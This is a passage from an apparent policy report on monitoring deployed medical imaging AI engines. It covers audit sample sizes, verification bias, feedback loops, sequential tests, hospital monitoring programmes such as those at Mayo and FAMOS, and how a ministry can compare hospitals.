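Testing a few of the unflagged patients does not solve the problem by itself. If the hospital also tests one in ten of them, it finds on average 0.5 of the 5 missed patients and confirms that 90.25 people are healthy. Among tested patients, sensitivity is then 45 ÷ 45.5, or 98.9%, compared with a true figure of 90%, and specificity is 90.25 ÷ 137.75, or 65.5%, compared with a true figure of 95%. This error is called verification bias, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes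 the same pattern of overestimated sensitivity and underestimated specificity.

The correction counts each tested patient in proportion to the number of patients they represent. Here each tested patient who was not flagged counts ten times, which restores the 5 missed patients and the 90% sensitivity. *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* applies this correction to a questionnaire for compression of the spinal cord in the neck. Doctors had ordered an MRI scan for 82.6% of patients with a positive result but only 19.8% of those with a negative one. The correction cut the estimated share of patients with the condition from 36.1% to 20.1%. It gave a sensitivity of 87.4%, but because so few patients with a negative result were scanned, the uncertainty range was wide, from 67.1% to 100%.

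The correction also assumes that the tested patients are typical of their group. If doctors test the unflagged patients who seem most ill, the estimate of missed cases will be too high. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients removes this problem, and Chen and colleagues recommend either doing that or testing everyone. In their example from the Philippines, raising an engine's threshold appeared to increase the share of missed tuberculosis cases from 4.4% to 10.0%. Most people with a negative result from the engine never had a laboratory test, so the true number of missed cases is unknown.

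### How many scans to re-read

The number of diseased patients needed to measure sensitivity depends on the margin of error:

number = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin² = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² = 138

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points with 95% confidence (a factor of 1.96), an auditor needs about 138 diseased patients. At a prevalence of 5%, finding that many takes about 2,770 randomly chosen scans, which one hospital's engine processes in nearly three weeks. If a radiologist needs two minutes for each scan, the audit takes more than 90 hours.

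Small audits of unflagged scans can be falsely reassuring. Only about 1 in 180 of these scans comes from a patient with the disease, so a radiologist who re-reads 100 of them has a 58% chance of finding no missed cases. As a rule of thumb, if an audit of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. After 100 clean scans, up to 3% of unflagged patients could have the disease. That would mean 27 missed patients a week and a sensitivity of 62%.

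Some auditors only need to decide whether a batch of results is acceptable. Chetverikov, Arzamasov and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to Sampling*, worked out a rule for checks on imaging engines in Moscow, where the health department inspects samples every month. Staff examine a sample and accept the batch if no more than two results are defective. The researchers compared the chance of accepting a bad batch, with 10% defects, and the chance of rejecting a good one, with 1% defects:

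| Sample size | Bad batch accepted | Good batch rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41% | 0% |
| 50 | 11% | 1% |
| 80 | 1% | 5% |
| 138 | 0% | 16% |

They chose the larger sample of 80, which rejects more good batches because the limit of two defects stays the same. This rule suits faults that can occur on any scan, such as a badly marked image. It is of little use for finding missed disease, because 80 random scans from the X-ray example would include only about four patients with the disease.

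### Getting more from each label

An auditor can reduce the reading by choosing scans from separate groups, or strata. The flagged patients already have further tests in normal care, so the radiologist only needs to re-read unflagged scans. It also helps to take more of the scans that scored just below the threshold, where missed disease is likelier. Suppose that the 100 highest-scoring unflagged scans in each 1,000 contain 4 of the 5 missed patients. For a national audit of the 20 hospitals, with the same margin of 5 points, the approximate numbers are:

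| How the auditor chooses scans | Scans to re-read |
|---|---|
| At random from all scans | 2,770 |
| At random from unflagged scans | 2,250 |
| 470 high-scoring and 680 low-scoring unflagged scans | 1,150 |

The auditor then has to weight the results. About 20 of the 1,150 scans (1.7%) would show missed disease, three times the true rate among unflagged patients. Without weights, the auditor would estimate sensitivity at 74% instead of 90%. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* warns of the same mistake in studies that deliberately include extra positive cases. Low-scoring scans must stay in the sample even though they rarely show disease, because if a new scanner blurred lesions, the scans with missed disease would be among them.

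Another way to save labels is to combine a small labelled sample with the engine's own confidence on every scan:

estimated accuracy = mean confidence on all scans + (accuracy − mean confidence) in the labelled sample

Suppose the engine's mean confidence is 97.2% on all of a month's scans. In a random sample of 400, its mean confidence is 96.8% but it is right on only 94.5%, so it is overconfident by 2.3 points. Subtracting 2.3 from 97.2 gives an estimated accuracy of 94.9% for the month. This is slightly higher than 94.5% because the sample happened to contain harder scans than usual. The earlier methods based on confidence fail when the scores are badly calibrated. This method uses the sample's labels to correct the error, so poor scores only make the estimate less precise.

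Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches on non-medical images in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. Stratified sampling cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on one dataset and fivefold on another, but saved none on a third. The saving was largest when the predictions of the model's accuracy were good. Adding the confidence correction to a stratified sample made little difference. These results are for overall accuracy, so a ministry should not expect a tenfold saving when it measures sensitivity for a rare disease.

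The later paper *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses which of several prediction models to run on each case, given their costs, and sets the chance that an expert will review the case. That chance is higher for cases with larger expected errors. A reviewed case that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. The method often gave narrower margins of error than methods with a single model, though the gain varied with costs and budgets. It needs an initial set of fully labelled cases, which the researchers did not count in the budget. Their medical test used AI-written summaries of laboratory results with errors the researchers had planted in the records, so it is unknown how well the method works on a hospital's real errors.

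### When treatment makes a good engine look wrong

An engine that predicts a future event is harder to check than one that diagnoses an existing condition, because its prediction can change what happens. Suppose a sepsis engine flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those cases. Only 20 patients go into shock, so the measured positive predictive value is 20% instead of 50%. More effective treatment would make the engine look even less accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such an engine a victim of its own success.

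A harmful engine can also look accurate. Suppose an engine gives a group of patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least 10%. Those patients do not get the machine, and they die as predicted. If the maker retrains the engine on these records, the group's predicted survival falls to zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes more generally that an engine can stay accurate after deployment while causing harm, and that a decline in how well it ranks patients may be a sign of benefit. A regulator that withdrew every predictive engine whose measured accuracy fell could therefore withdraw some of the most useful ones.

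This problem affects the X-ray engine less, because treatment after the scan cannot change whether the disease was present when the scan was taken. Treatment can still leave the diagnosis unconfirmed, for instance if antibiotics cure a pneumonia before anyone checks for it.

One remedy is to check only the patients who did not get the extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is valid. These patients are mostly at low risk, so the engine's overall accuracy among them is misleading, and the hospital should check its calibration instead. This works if doctors decide on treatment using only information that the hospital records, or if the bias from any unrecorded reasons stays constant.

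The drawback is slower detection where doctors trust the engine most. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few high-risk patients to check. When the engine's errors grew mainly among those patients, the alarm came much later than it did when doctors ignored the engine.

Another remedy is to assign some patients' treatment at random. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared the options for an algorithm that predicts unplanned readmissions, where the treatment is an early follow-up appointment. In the randomised version, chance partly decides who gets an appointment, and each patient's result is weighted by the inverse of the probability that they would receive the treatment they got. This removes the need to guess why doctors treated one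 patient and not another, but some patients get care that their doctor would not have chosen.

In the simulations, randomising sped up detection when the engine's errors grew among patients with an appointment, but slowed it when they grew among patients without one, because randomising left fewer patients in that group. Ignoring the effect of treatment gave erratic results. The most reliable method was to look for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, and it worked about as well without randomisation. Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice for this engine, although it does not produce a familiar figure such as sensitivity and can raise an alarm because the engine was badly calibrated from the start.

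A hospital can also keep a group of patients whose doctors never see the engine's score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this to get unbiased data for retraining, and the same data can be used to measure accuracy. A larger group gives a better engine for everyone else but leaves more people without its help. The paper proves that, with the best group size, the total loss from these two effects can grow as slowly as the population to the power of two-thirds, so eight times as many patients means about four times the loss. This favours one national group over many local ones.

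Hold-out groups are hardest to justify ethically where the engine matters most. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) accepts a hold-out group without individual consent only where the predicted event would not cause immediate serious harm and the patients are not in a compromised position. Asking for volunteers avoids some objections but gives a biased sample. Assigning whole clinics or hospitals at random may protect patients better. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend similar trials to test whether an engine improves patients' outcomes, but warn that a trial can take years and the engine may be out of date by then. Recording how often staff act on each alert is much cheaper than a trial. If staff nearly always treat flagged patients and few of those patients then become ill, the engine may be working.

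### Separate tests for data and performance

The separate tests that Dolin and colleagues propose for the data and for performance each start from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the hospital gives up only if the evidence against it is strong:

- data test: the distribution of the data is the same as at baseline
- performance test: performance has fallen by no more than the tolerance

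They separate the two questions because the answers lead to different actions. A change in the data with steady performance may need only a note in the log, while a fall in performance needs a repair. In their scheme, the hospital runs the performance test only after a significant result on the data test. If the performance result is also significant, the hospital identifies the affected group of patients, collects labels for those patients and recalibrates the engine. They add a test against a fixed minimum, such as a sensitivity of 85%, to catch an engine that declines in small steps while the hospital keeps updating its baseline.

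If a data test without labels comes first, it would miss pure concept drift and never trigger the performance test. Dolin and colleagues' test for concept drift uses labels, so a hospital needs some labels all the time, even when nothing seems to have changed.

One position paper suggests several ways to measure accuracy with fewer confirmed diagnoses, though it presents them as open problems. A hospital can use substitutes that arrive sooner, such as laboratory results, billing codes or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. It can also ask experts to label the most informative cases, such as those on which several models disagree. Substitute labels can themselves drift. For example, if a hospital changes its billing rules, the AI may suddenly appear to get worse.

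A more basic objection is that the performance test presumes the engine is fine unless the data show otherwise, so a test that finds nothing may only mean the sample was too small. Suppose baseline sensitivity is 90%, a fall of up to 5 points is tolerated, and sensitivity has really fallen to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, the hospital needs about 340 diseased patients, or 6,800 random scans. A smaller audit would often miss the fall. A regulator could instead require evidence that the fall is smaller than 5 points. An engine that had not changed would then need about 280 diseased patients for an 80% chance of passing, but a lack of data would count against it.

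The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, which is untrue when one patient has several scans. Dolin and colleagues leave language models and a full analysis of cause and effect to future work. Without that analysis, a performance test would count the prevented cases of septic shock as the engine's mistakes.

### Tests that allow a look every week

A hospital that runs an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level on new data every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Feng and colleagues' 2022 method sets a limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, say 10%, and divides it among the tests. In simulations, the actual false alarm rate exceeded this limit when there was little baseline data.

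Dolin and colleagues also mention tests that stay valid no matter how often the hospital checks the results. A simple one keeps a running total that starts at 1. To test whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, the auditor multiplies the total by 2 (0.20 ÷ 0.10) for each diseased patient the engine missed and by 0.89 (0.80 ÷ 0.90) for each one it caught. If sensitivity is still at least 90%, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the auditor checks after every patient. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the total reaches 20 after about 75 diseased patients on average, which takes about 1,500 random scans.

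A CUSUM chart adds up the logarithms of these same ratios. Unlike the chart, the betting total has no floor, so it can shrink to almost nothing during a good year, and a later fall in sensitivity then takes much longer to show. Neither method reliably measures the size of the fall, so a hospital that gets an alarm still needs a labelled sample to estimate it.

### Engines that report without a radiologist

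Most hospitals get some labels without extra work because a radiologist also reads each scan. They lose this source of labels when an AI engine issues reports alone. The Lithuanian company Oxipit has European approval for an engine that does this for chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) examine whether Britain could allow autonomous reporting. It is currently illegal there because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, but a 30% shortage of radiologists makes it attractive.

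Radiology departments normally find errors through discrepancy audits, which compare one reading with another. An X-ray that only the AI has read has no second reading for comparison. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the scans that the AI calls normal. They expect that incident reports from staff would not be enough, since few people report problems with medical devices.

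They do not give a sample size, but one can be estimated from the running example. They cite engines set to a sensitivity above 99%, with specificities between 28% and 67%. At 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity, each hospital's engine would report about 475 scans a week as normal, and one in 950 of these would be from a patient with disease. If radiologists re-read a random 5% of the normal reports across the 20 hospitals, they would read about 475 extra scans a week and should find about 2 missed patients in four weeks. If sensitivity had fallen to 95%, they should find about 10, so a ministry could detect the change in about a month. A single hospital re-reading 5% would check only 24 scans a week and could go for months without finding a missed patient.

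Scans the engine has called normal should be mixed into the ordinary worklist so that radiologists don't know which ones they are, because radiologists who know may just agree with the engine. Mixing the scans would also address another concern of Nash and colleagues, that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. The engine's maker and the hospital also need to agree on what "normal" means, because a reader who counts harmless old scars as abnormal will record errors that another reader would not. To find cancers too faint for any reader to see, the ministry can match the engine's normal reports against the cancer registry a year or more later.

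## What have hospital monitoring programmes found?

Only a few hospitals have published results from monitoring their AI engines in daily use. The faults they describe are mostly broken connections, crashes and changes in how staff use an engine. These hospitals report much less about accuracy, which is harder to check.

### Mayo Clinic's 17 radiology engines

The most detailed account comes from the Mayo Clinic. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team there monitors 17 radiology engines of its own that it has put into clinical use since 2019. Twelve mainly outline organs and other structures, and five process images, for example by reducing noise. Staff review the output of all 17. Together the engines run more than 10,000 times a week, though one that measures body composition on CT scans accounts for over three-quarters of the runs.

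The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists were often the first to notice that results were missing, and their reports were late as a result. The team now makes three kinds of check:

- Every day, software emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use, and clinicians report errors through the hospital's ticket system.
- Every week, the team looks at run counts, failures and image data on dashboards and control charts. It also gets an alert when a new scanner model appears or a scanner setting falls outside its previous range.
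- Every year, the team reviews each engine, asks its users for their opinions and looks for the kinds of image that cause failures.

These are the problems and requests that Cook and colleagues report:

| What the team noticed | Cause | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of an engine that maps nerve fibres fell to zero | The description stored with the scans had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised them | Ran the engine on request, then corrected the routing rules |
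| Weekly runs of a prostate engine fell to zero | Changes to the hospital's computer systems had cut it off | Retired it, because another engine could do the job |
| Responses to the body-composition results jumped | A new user was responding to results they did not need | Explained the mistake and improved the training material |
| An engine that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed | New CT scanners produced images too large for it | Excluded those images and began work on a new model |
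| Users of an engine that combines PET scans with CT or MRI wanted it to handle more radioactive tracers | The engine supported too few | Gave the improvement priority |

A week with no runs is easy to notice, but it means less for an engine that hospitals seldom use. Three of Mayo's engines average three or four runs a week. If the runs are independent, an engine that averages four will have a week with none about once a year by chance, and one that averages three will have two or three such weeks a year.

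The team took longer to explain the crashes. Specialists use the engine's outline of the arteries to prepare 3D images. When the engine crashed, they had to start from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists reported the crashes one at a time, and each case looked different. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. The team didn't compare scanners until the annual review, when it found that many of the failures came from new photon-counting CT machines, which often produce larger images and thinner slices.

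The engine worked on some of these scans for more than an hour before crashing, longer than a specialist needed to do the work by hand. The team no longer sends it images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than half a millimetre. This ended the long waits, but specialists must outline the arteries on those scans themselves until the new model is ready. With a weekly chart of failures for each scanner model, the team would probably have seen the pattern months earlier.

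Cook and colleagues also show how hard it is to measure whether anybody uses an engine. Run counts overstate use, because an engine may process scans whose results nobody opens. For four engines, radiologists can click to accept a result, reject it or send it for correction, but counting these clicks understates use, because a radiologist can use a result without clicking. Counting mentions in radiology reports also misses some use, because radiologists rarely comment on an image that an engine has only made clearer. A ministry that compares use between hospitals needs the same measure from all of them.

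None of the published examples involves a fall in diagnostic accuracy. The team comes closest to a routine accuracy check with three engines whose outlines specialists correct by hand. It saves the corrected outlines and can measure how much they overlap with the originals. The article describes this method but gives no results from it.

### Stanford and Unilabs

Mayo's daily and weekly checks mostly concern system integrity, meaning whether the software runs as it should. Stanford's framework, described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), also covers performance and impact, and builds all three into the hospital's formal procedures for governing AI. Impact is separate from the other two because accurate software that runs every day may still not help anyone.

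One of Stanford's engines predicts which laboratory tests are unlikely to be useful. According to Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals, Stanford tracks how often doctors accept or override this engine's alerts and collects their comments. From the override rate alone, Stanford could not tell whether doctors think the prediction is wrong or have another reason to order the test. This programme is separate from Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model for brain bleeds.

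Unilabs, a European company that provides laboratory and imaging services, monitors its AI engines over time, including their technical reliability and how the people who read scans interact with them. Dean, Montañà and colleagues described the programme in the *Korean Journal of Radiology* in 2025. deepc, which sells a radiology AI platform, held a webinar with Dean in March 2026. The company recommends monitoring the system's technical performance, the algorithm's stability and how clinicians use the results.

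### A trial of three monitors at two British hospital groups

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) checks the images, the AI engine's findings and the readers' responses. It is federated, meaning that each hospital processes its own images and sends only summary figures to a shared dashboard. Luis and colleagues tested it on stored chest X-rays, 898 from one large NHS trust and 564 from another. NHS trusts are the public bodies that run hospitals in most of Britain. Two commercial engines read the scans, and each scan's results appeared on the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after the image arrived.

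To check the images, the researchers converted each one into an embedding and reduced it to 27 numbers that kept 88% of the variation. They then calculated Hotelling's T², a measure of how unusual an image is. With the numbers on a common scale, it amounts to

T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²

where each z is the number of standard deviations between the image and the average. The average scan scores about 27. The researchers treated any scan above 53.3 as an outlier and found 78 among the 898 at the first site, or 8.7%.

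The researchers derived the cut-off from the score that one scan in ten exceeds, so it would flag just under a tenth of almost any set of scans, whatever their quality. In the running X-ray example, 8.7% would mean 87 outliers a week at each hospital, nearly as many as the 92.5 patients the engine flags for disease. A hospital would do better to set the cut-off during a baseline period, keep it constant, and investigate if the number of outliers rises.

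The reasons for the outliers are more useful. Luis and colleagues list poor positioning of the patient in 43 scans, implants or medical devices in 16 and image artefacts in 12, with some scans in more than one group. Radiographers could use this information straight away to correct poor positioning. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the outliers had real quality problems, but they give causes for 66 of the 78, or 85%. They did not test whether the engines made more mistakes on these scans.

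The second monitor used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, which add up evidence that an engine is reporting a finding more or less often than expected. Reporting rates for most findings were stable. One engine reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two changes in the aorta less often. The other engine reported masses in the middle of the chest more often than expected.

Neither vendor updated its engine during the study, so updates did not cause these four signals. They could have arisen by chance. Each finding had two charts, each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If the two engines had 40 findings between them, the 80 charts would produce about four false alarms on average without any real change.

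For the third monitor, four people at each site read 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months and accepted or rejected the engine's results:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Experienced radiographers qualified to write reports | Senior trainee radiologists |
| Working conditions | Time set aside for the study | Alongside clinical and on-call work |
| Agreement with the engine, by reader and session | 44% to 89% | 56% to 100% |
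| Session coefficient | −0.010 | 0.074 |
| P-value | .721 | .020 |
| Readers who crossed a control limit | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The session coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds of agreement from one session to the next. At site 2, the odds grew by a factor of e^0.074, or 1.077, each session, so expected agreement rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The estimate is imprecise. With the same starting point, the 95% confidence interval allows agreement in the tenth session to be anywhere from 73% to 89%.

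The individual charts show different patterns for the four readers at site 2. One reader agreed with the engine increasingly often and came close to the upper limit, another agreed less often over time, and the other two had no lasting trend. The test for the whole site could detect a smaller change than any one reader's chart because it used 720 readings instead of 180.

The researchers write in the abstract that the rise suggests automation bias, but in the article they treat it only as a reason to investigate, which is the safer reading. They used different scans in each session and did not balance them for difficulty, so easier scans in later sessions could also have raised agreement. The two groups of readers differed in both experience and workload, so the study can't show which of these, if either, explains the difference between the sites.

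FAMOS was tested in a simulation on old scans, so its performance in live care is still unproven. The research team included staff of Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. The simulation did not test whether anyone could correct a problem after a signal.

The platform also kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The second site's data had been deleted by the time the researchers tried to extract it, so the results for images and findings cover only the first site. Luis and colleagues recommend longer storage and automatic copying. A ministry could keep the data until the last of the labels it plans to use becomes available. For example, if it checks for missed cancers against a registry two years after a scan, it will need the engine's original scores and the software version used that day.

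### What British radiologists are told to monitor

The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, sets out four steps for hospital departments. They should list every engine with its software version and installation dates, decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. The guidance takes its three headings for monitoring from the Unilabs work:

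- people: whether all users are using the engine as intended
- process: whether it receives all the relevant scans and returns results promptly
- product: whether its findings are accurate

Under the guidance, departments should audit the engine against pathology results or patients' outcomes where they can, and otherwise against radiologists' reports or follow-up scans. They should also track disagreements between staff and the engine, compare results between scanners and watch for changes in the patient population. Each department should make one person responsible for this work, with regular reports to the clinical director. Each hospital sets its own audit frequency, sample size and threshold for action.

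Its main example is an audit of an engine that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. At first the engine runs in shadow mode, which means that clinicians do not see its answers. Staff compare these answers with the radiologists' reports, and an expert ideally re-reads the scans on which they differ. The department can then calculate how many cases the engine would have added:

enhanced detection rate = confirmed cases found only by the engine ÷ all confirmed cases

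If the audit confirms 100 collapsed lungs and the radiologists' reports missed four that the engine found, the rate is 4%. The department repeats the audit once clinicians can see the results. In the guidance's example, disagreement rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, so staff review the affected cases and monitor more closely until they know the cause.

The expert in this audit sees only the scans on which the engine and the radiologist disagree. If both miss a collapsed lung, the audit counts the patient as healthy and overstates the engine's sensitivity. Blind re-reading of a random sample of scans that both called normal would find some of these cases.

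The guidance also describes a tool for measuring lung nodules on CT scans that began to report different nodule counts and sizes after a software update. Staff compared the two versions' results on scans that both had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in size was large enough to change decisions about follow-up. These differences are a reason for hospitals to test a new version on stored scans before using it on patients, although the comparison does not establish which version was right.

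Some failures come from what staff believe about an AI engine. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital uses an engine to move urgent brain scans up the reading list, but the engine is not approved for children. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming the engine will flag it. The report arrives several hours late. The hospital then keeps the engine for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the list. Charts of the engine's scores would not have revealed the radiographer's assumption.

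### How common is monitoring?

Published accounts of AI projects rarely describe what clinicians do after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI afterwards.

Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" is stronger than the finding supports, because a hospital may have monitoring that the study of its engine doesn't mention. He doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so readers can't use his article to check which deployments the review covered or what counted as formal oversight.

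The guidance available to hospitals has a similar gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating software that learns from data and supports clinical decisions. Nine contained no recommendations about involving health professionals. The other 23 included them in most stages, but none included them in monitoring after launch.

Hospitals can build clinician feedback into the software. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* describes a short form on which clinicians agree or disagree with the AI's result, correct the label, give a reason for any uncertainty, report a poor image and record what they did next. This gives investigators much more detail than a record that the clinician rejected the result. The corrected labels come from people who have seen the AI's result, so they cannot replace blind re-reading of the images.

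The results of a survey of US hospitals are less bleak than Yesil's summary. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals*, a 2026 review, reports that 58.1% of the hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024, though most of these did not check continuously for drift. It also reports that 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

In interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States discussed projects, most of which had not yet gone fully live.

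### Staff time and cost

None of these programmes has published what its monitoring costs. Luis and colleagues leave costs and staffing to future research. They suggest that one platform for many engines may be cheaper than a separate system for each, but have not tested this. The IHI, a US organisation that works to improve health care, says that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. Some organisations assign a team of one clinician, one data scientist and one IT specialist to each engine.

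The FAMOS study allows a rough estimate for the running example. Over three months, four readers at one hospital would complete 720 readings between them, which would take 24 hours in total if each reading takes two minutes. Checking 87 outliers a week at one minute each would take another 19 hours. For all 20 hospitals, that comes to about 860 hours a quarter, excluding time spent investigating signals or repairing faults.

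A hospital can reduce this by recording the responses staff already give during normal work, as Mayo does for four engines. It can also concentrate on the engines that could do the most harm. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends lighter checks for lower-risk uses, so that monitoring does not cancel out the time AI saves. The College also notes that some NHS trusts lack software to search reports automatically, and suggests that they review a smaller number of cases by hand.

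### Has monitoring prevented harm?

These reports do not show whether monitoring helps patients. Mayo's team found faults that had delayed work, but its article has no data on patients' outcomes and no comparison with similar hospitals that did not monitor their engines. FAMOS processed old scans, so it could not have changed anyone's care.

Wider research offers little help. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of engines after deployment, describes the evidence as fragmented on when engines start to get worse and which signals detect it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found so few studies measuring how engines affect patients that, for most engines, even this effect is unknown.

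A ministry could get better evidence by introducing monitoring in stages. It might choose ten of the 20 hospitals at random to start first, then compare the two groups on how long faults last and how many diagnoses are late. If the X-ray engine's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% at one hospital, the engine would miss five more patients a week, so finding the fault after four weeks instead of 20 would prevent 80 missed diagnoses. But faults this serious may be too rare for a comparison of 20 hospitals to detect any difference in patients' outcomes.

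The time taken to find a fault is easier to measure. A ministry could create faults in a test copy of the system, for example by blocking all scans from one machine, and record how long staff take to notice and fix them. This would test the monitoring without putting patients at risk, but it would not prove that faster repairs improve patients' health. To test that, Luis and colleagues suggest studies that combine monitoring with data on patients' outcomes. They cite LungIMPACT, a randomised NHS trial of AI that prioritised chest X-rays. The trial covered more than 90,000 scans.

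## What can a ministry see that a single hospital cannot?

A hospital whose flag count jumps can check its own scanners, patients and staff, but it cannot tell whether other hospitals have the same problem. A ministry that receives the same figures from all 20 hospitals can see where the change occurred, which often narrows down the cause before anyone labels a scan.

### Locating the cause

| Where the change appears | Likely cause | What to check first |
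|---|---|---|
| One engine at one hospital | A scanner, the patients or the staff there | Flags by scanner and ward |
| All engines at one hospital | The hospital's computer systems or a new mix of patients | Scans sent and failed |
| Every hospital on one software version, but not on others | The vendor's update | Both versions on the same stored scans |
| One scanner model at several hospitals | The scanner's software or settings | Version numbers in the image files |
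| Engines from different vendors at many hospitals | The population, for example an outbreak | Laboratory and disease reports |

A ministry can also use pooled figures to detect changes too small for any one hospital to notice. Suppose 12 of the 20 hospitals install a new version of the X-ray engine with a specificity of 94% instead of 95%. Each should expect 102 flags per 1,000 scans instead of 92.5. At a single hospital, the extra 9.5 flags are about one standard deviation, well within ordinary variation. For the 12 hospitals together, the increase is 3.6 standard deviations, because chance variation largely cancels out over 12,000 scans. If the other eight hospitals stay at about 92.5, an outbreak is an unlikely explanation.

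The ministry can't compare updated hospitals with those still on the old version if the vendor updates every hospital in the same week. If influenza also arrives that week, nobody can separate its effects from the update's. It would be better for the vendor to update ten randomly chosen hospitals a few weeks before the rest.

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the US professional body for radiologists, offers comparisons of this kind through its Assess-AI registry. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site can compare its AI tools' results with national figures and similar hospitals' results. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that the registry can help link a change in results to a particular scanner or a new setting, such as a different CT slice thickness.

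All this requires several hospitals to use the same engine. The OECD reports that only 10% of medical imaging applications are in use on a national scale. If just one hospital uses an engine, the ministry can compare that engine only with other engines and with its own past data.

### What a national average hides

A ministry that plotted only the national flag rate would miss most local problems. If one hospital jumps from 92.5 to 135 flags per 1,000 scans, the national rate becomes

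(19 × 92.5 + 135) ÷ 20 = 94.6

The upper limit for 20,000 scans, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 98.6, so the national chart gives no signal. The hospital's own chart, with an upper limit of 120, would signal in more than nine weeks out of ten. Three hospitals would have to jump this far before the expected national rate passed its limit. If one hospital rose to 135 while another fell to 50, the national rate would not change.

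*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a simulation. The researchers' engine uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will clear a breast cancer. They divided about 300 test cases among four sites, altered some of the engine's scores, and compared each batch of scores with a baseline using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

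| What the monitor compared | Altered batches detected | Unaltered batches without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled, with a pooled baseline | 55% | 93% |
| Each site with the pooled baseline | 90% | 65% |
| Each site with its own baseline | 86% | 86% |
| Each site with its first batch in use | 66% | 80% |
| Each site with a pooled baseline that adapts to the site | 82% | 79% |

With the sites pooled, the test missed nearly half of the altered batches. Comparing each site with a pooled baseline caused false alarms in about a third of unaltered batches, probably because the sites already differed from one another. A separate baseline for each site gave the best balance between missed changes and false alarms. For a new site without one, the researchers start from the pooled baseline and gradually mix in the site's own scores, but only while the test finds no drift. These figures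 are rough because the changes were artificial and two sites had baselines of only 11 and 14 cases.

Rafael-Palou and colleagues also measure how widespread a problem is by the share of sites that signal at the same time. A ministry should calculate this share separately for each software version. If 5 of 20 hospitals signal, the overall share is 25%, but the share among hospitals using the new version may be 100%.

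### Comparing hospitals of different sizes

A league table of flag rates is misleading because small hospitals tend to end up at the top and bottom by chance. A funnel plot avoids this by placing each hospital's rate on the vertical axis and its number of scans on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the expected rate, and control limits on either side move closer together as the number of scans grows:

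limits = expected rate ± 3 × √(expected rate × (1 − expected rate) ÷ scans)

For the X-ray engine, these limits are:

| Scans in the week | Lower limit, flags per 1,000 | Upper limit, flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 38 | 147 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 120 |
| 4,000 | 79 | 106 |

A rate of 110 is therefore unremarkable at the two smaller hospitals but needs an explanation at the largest.

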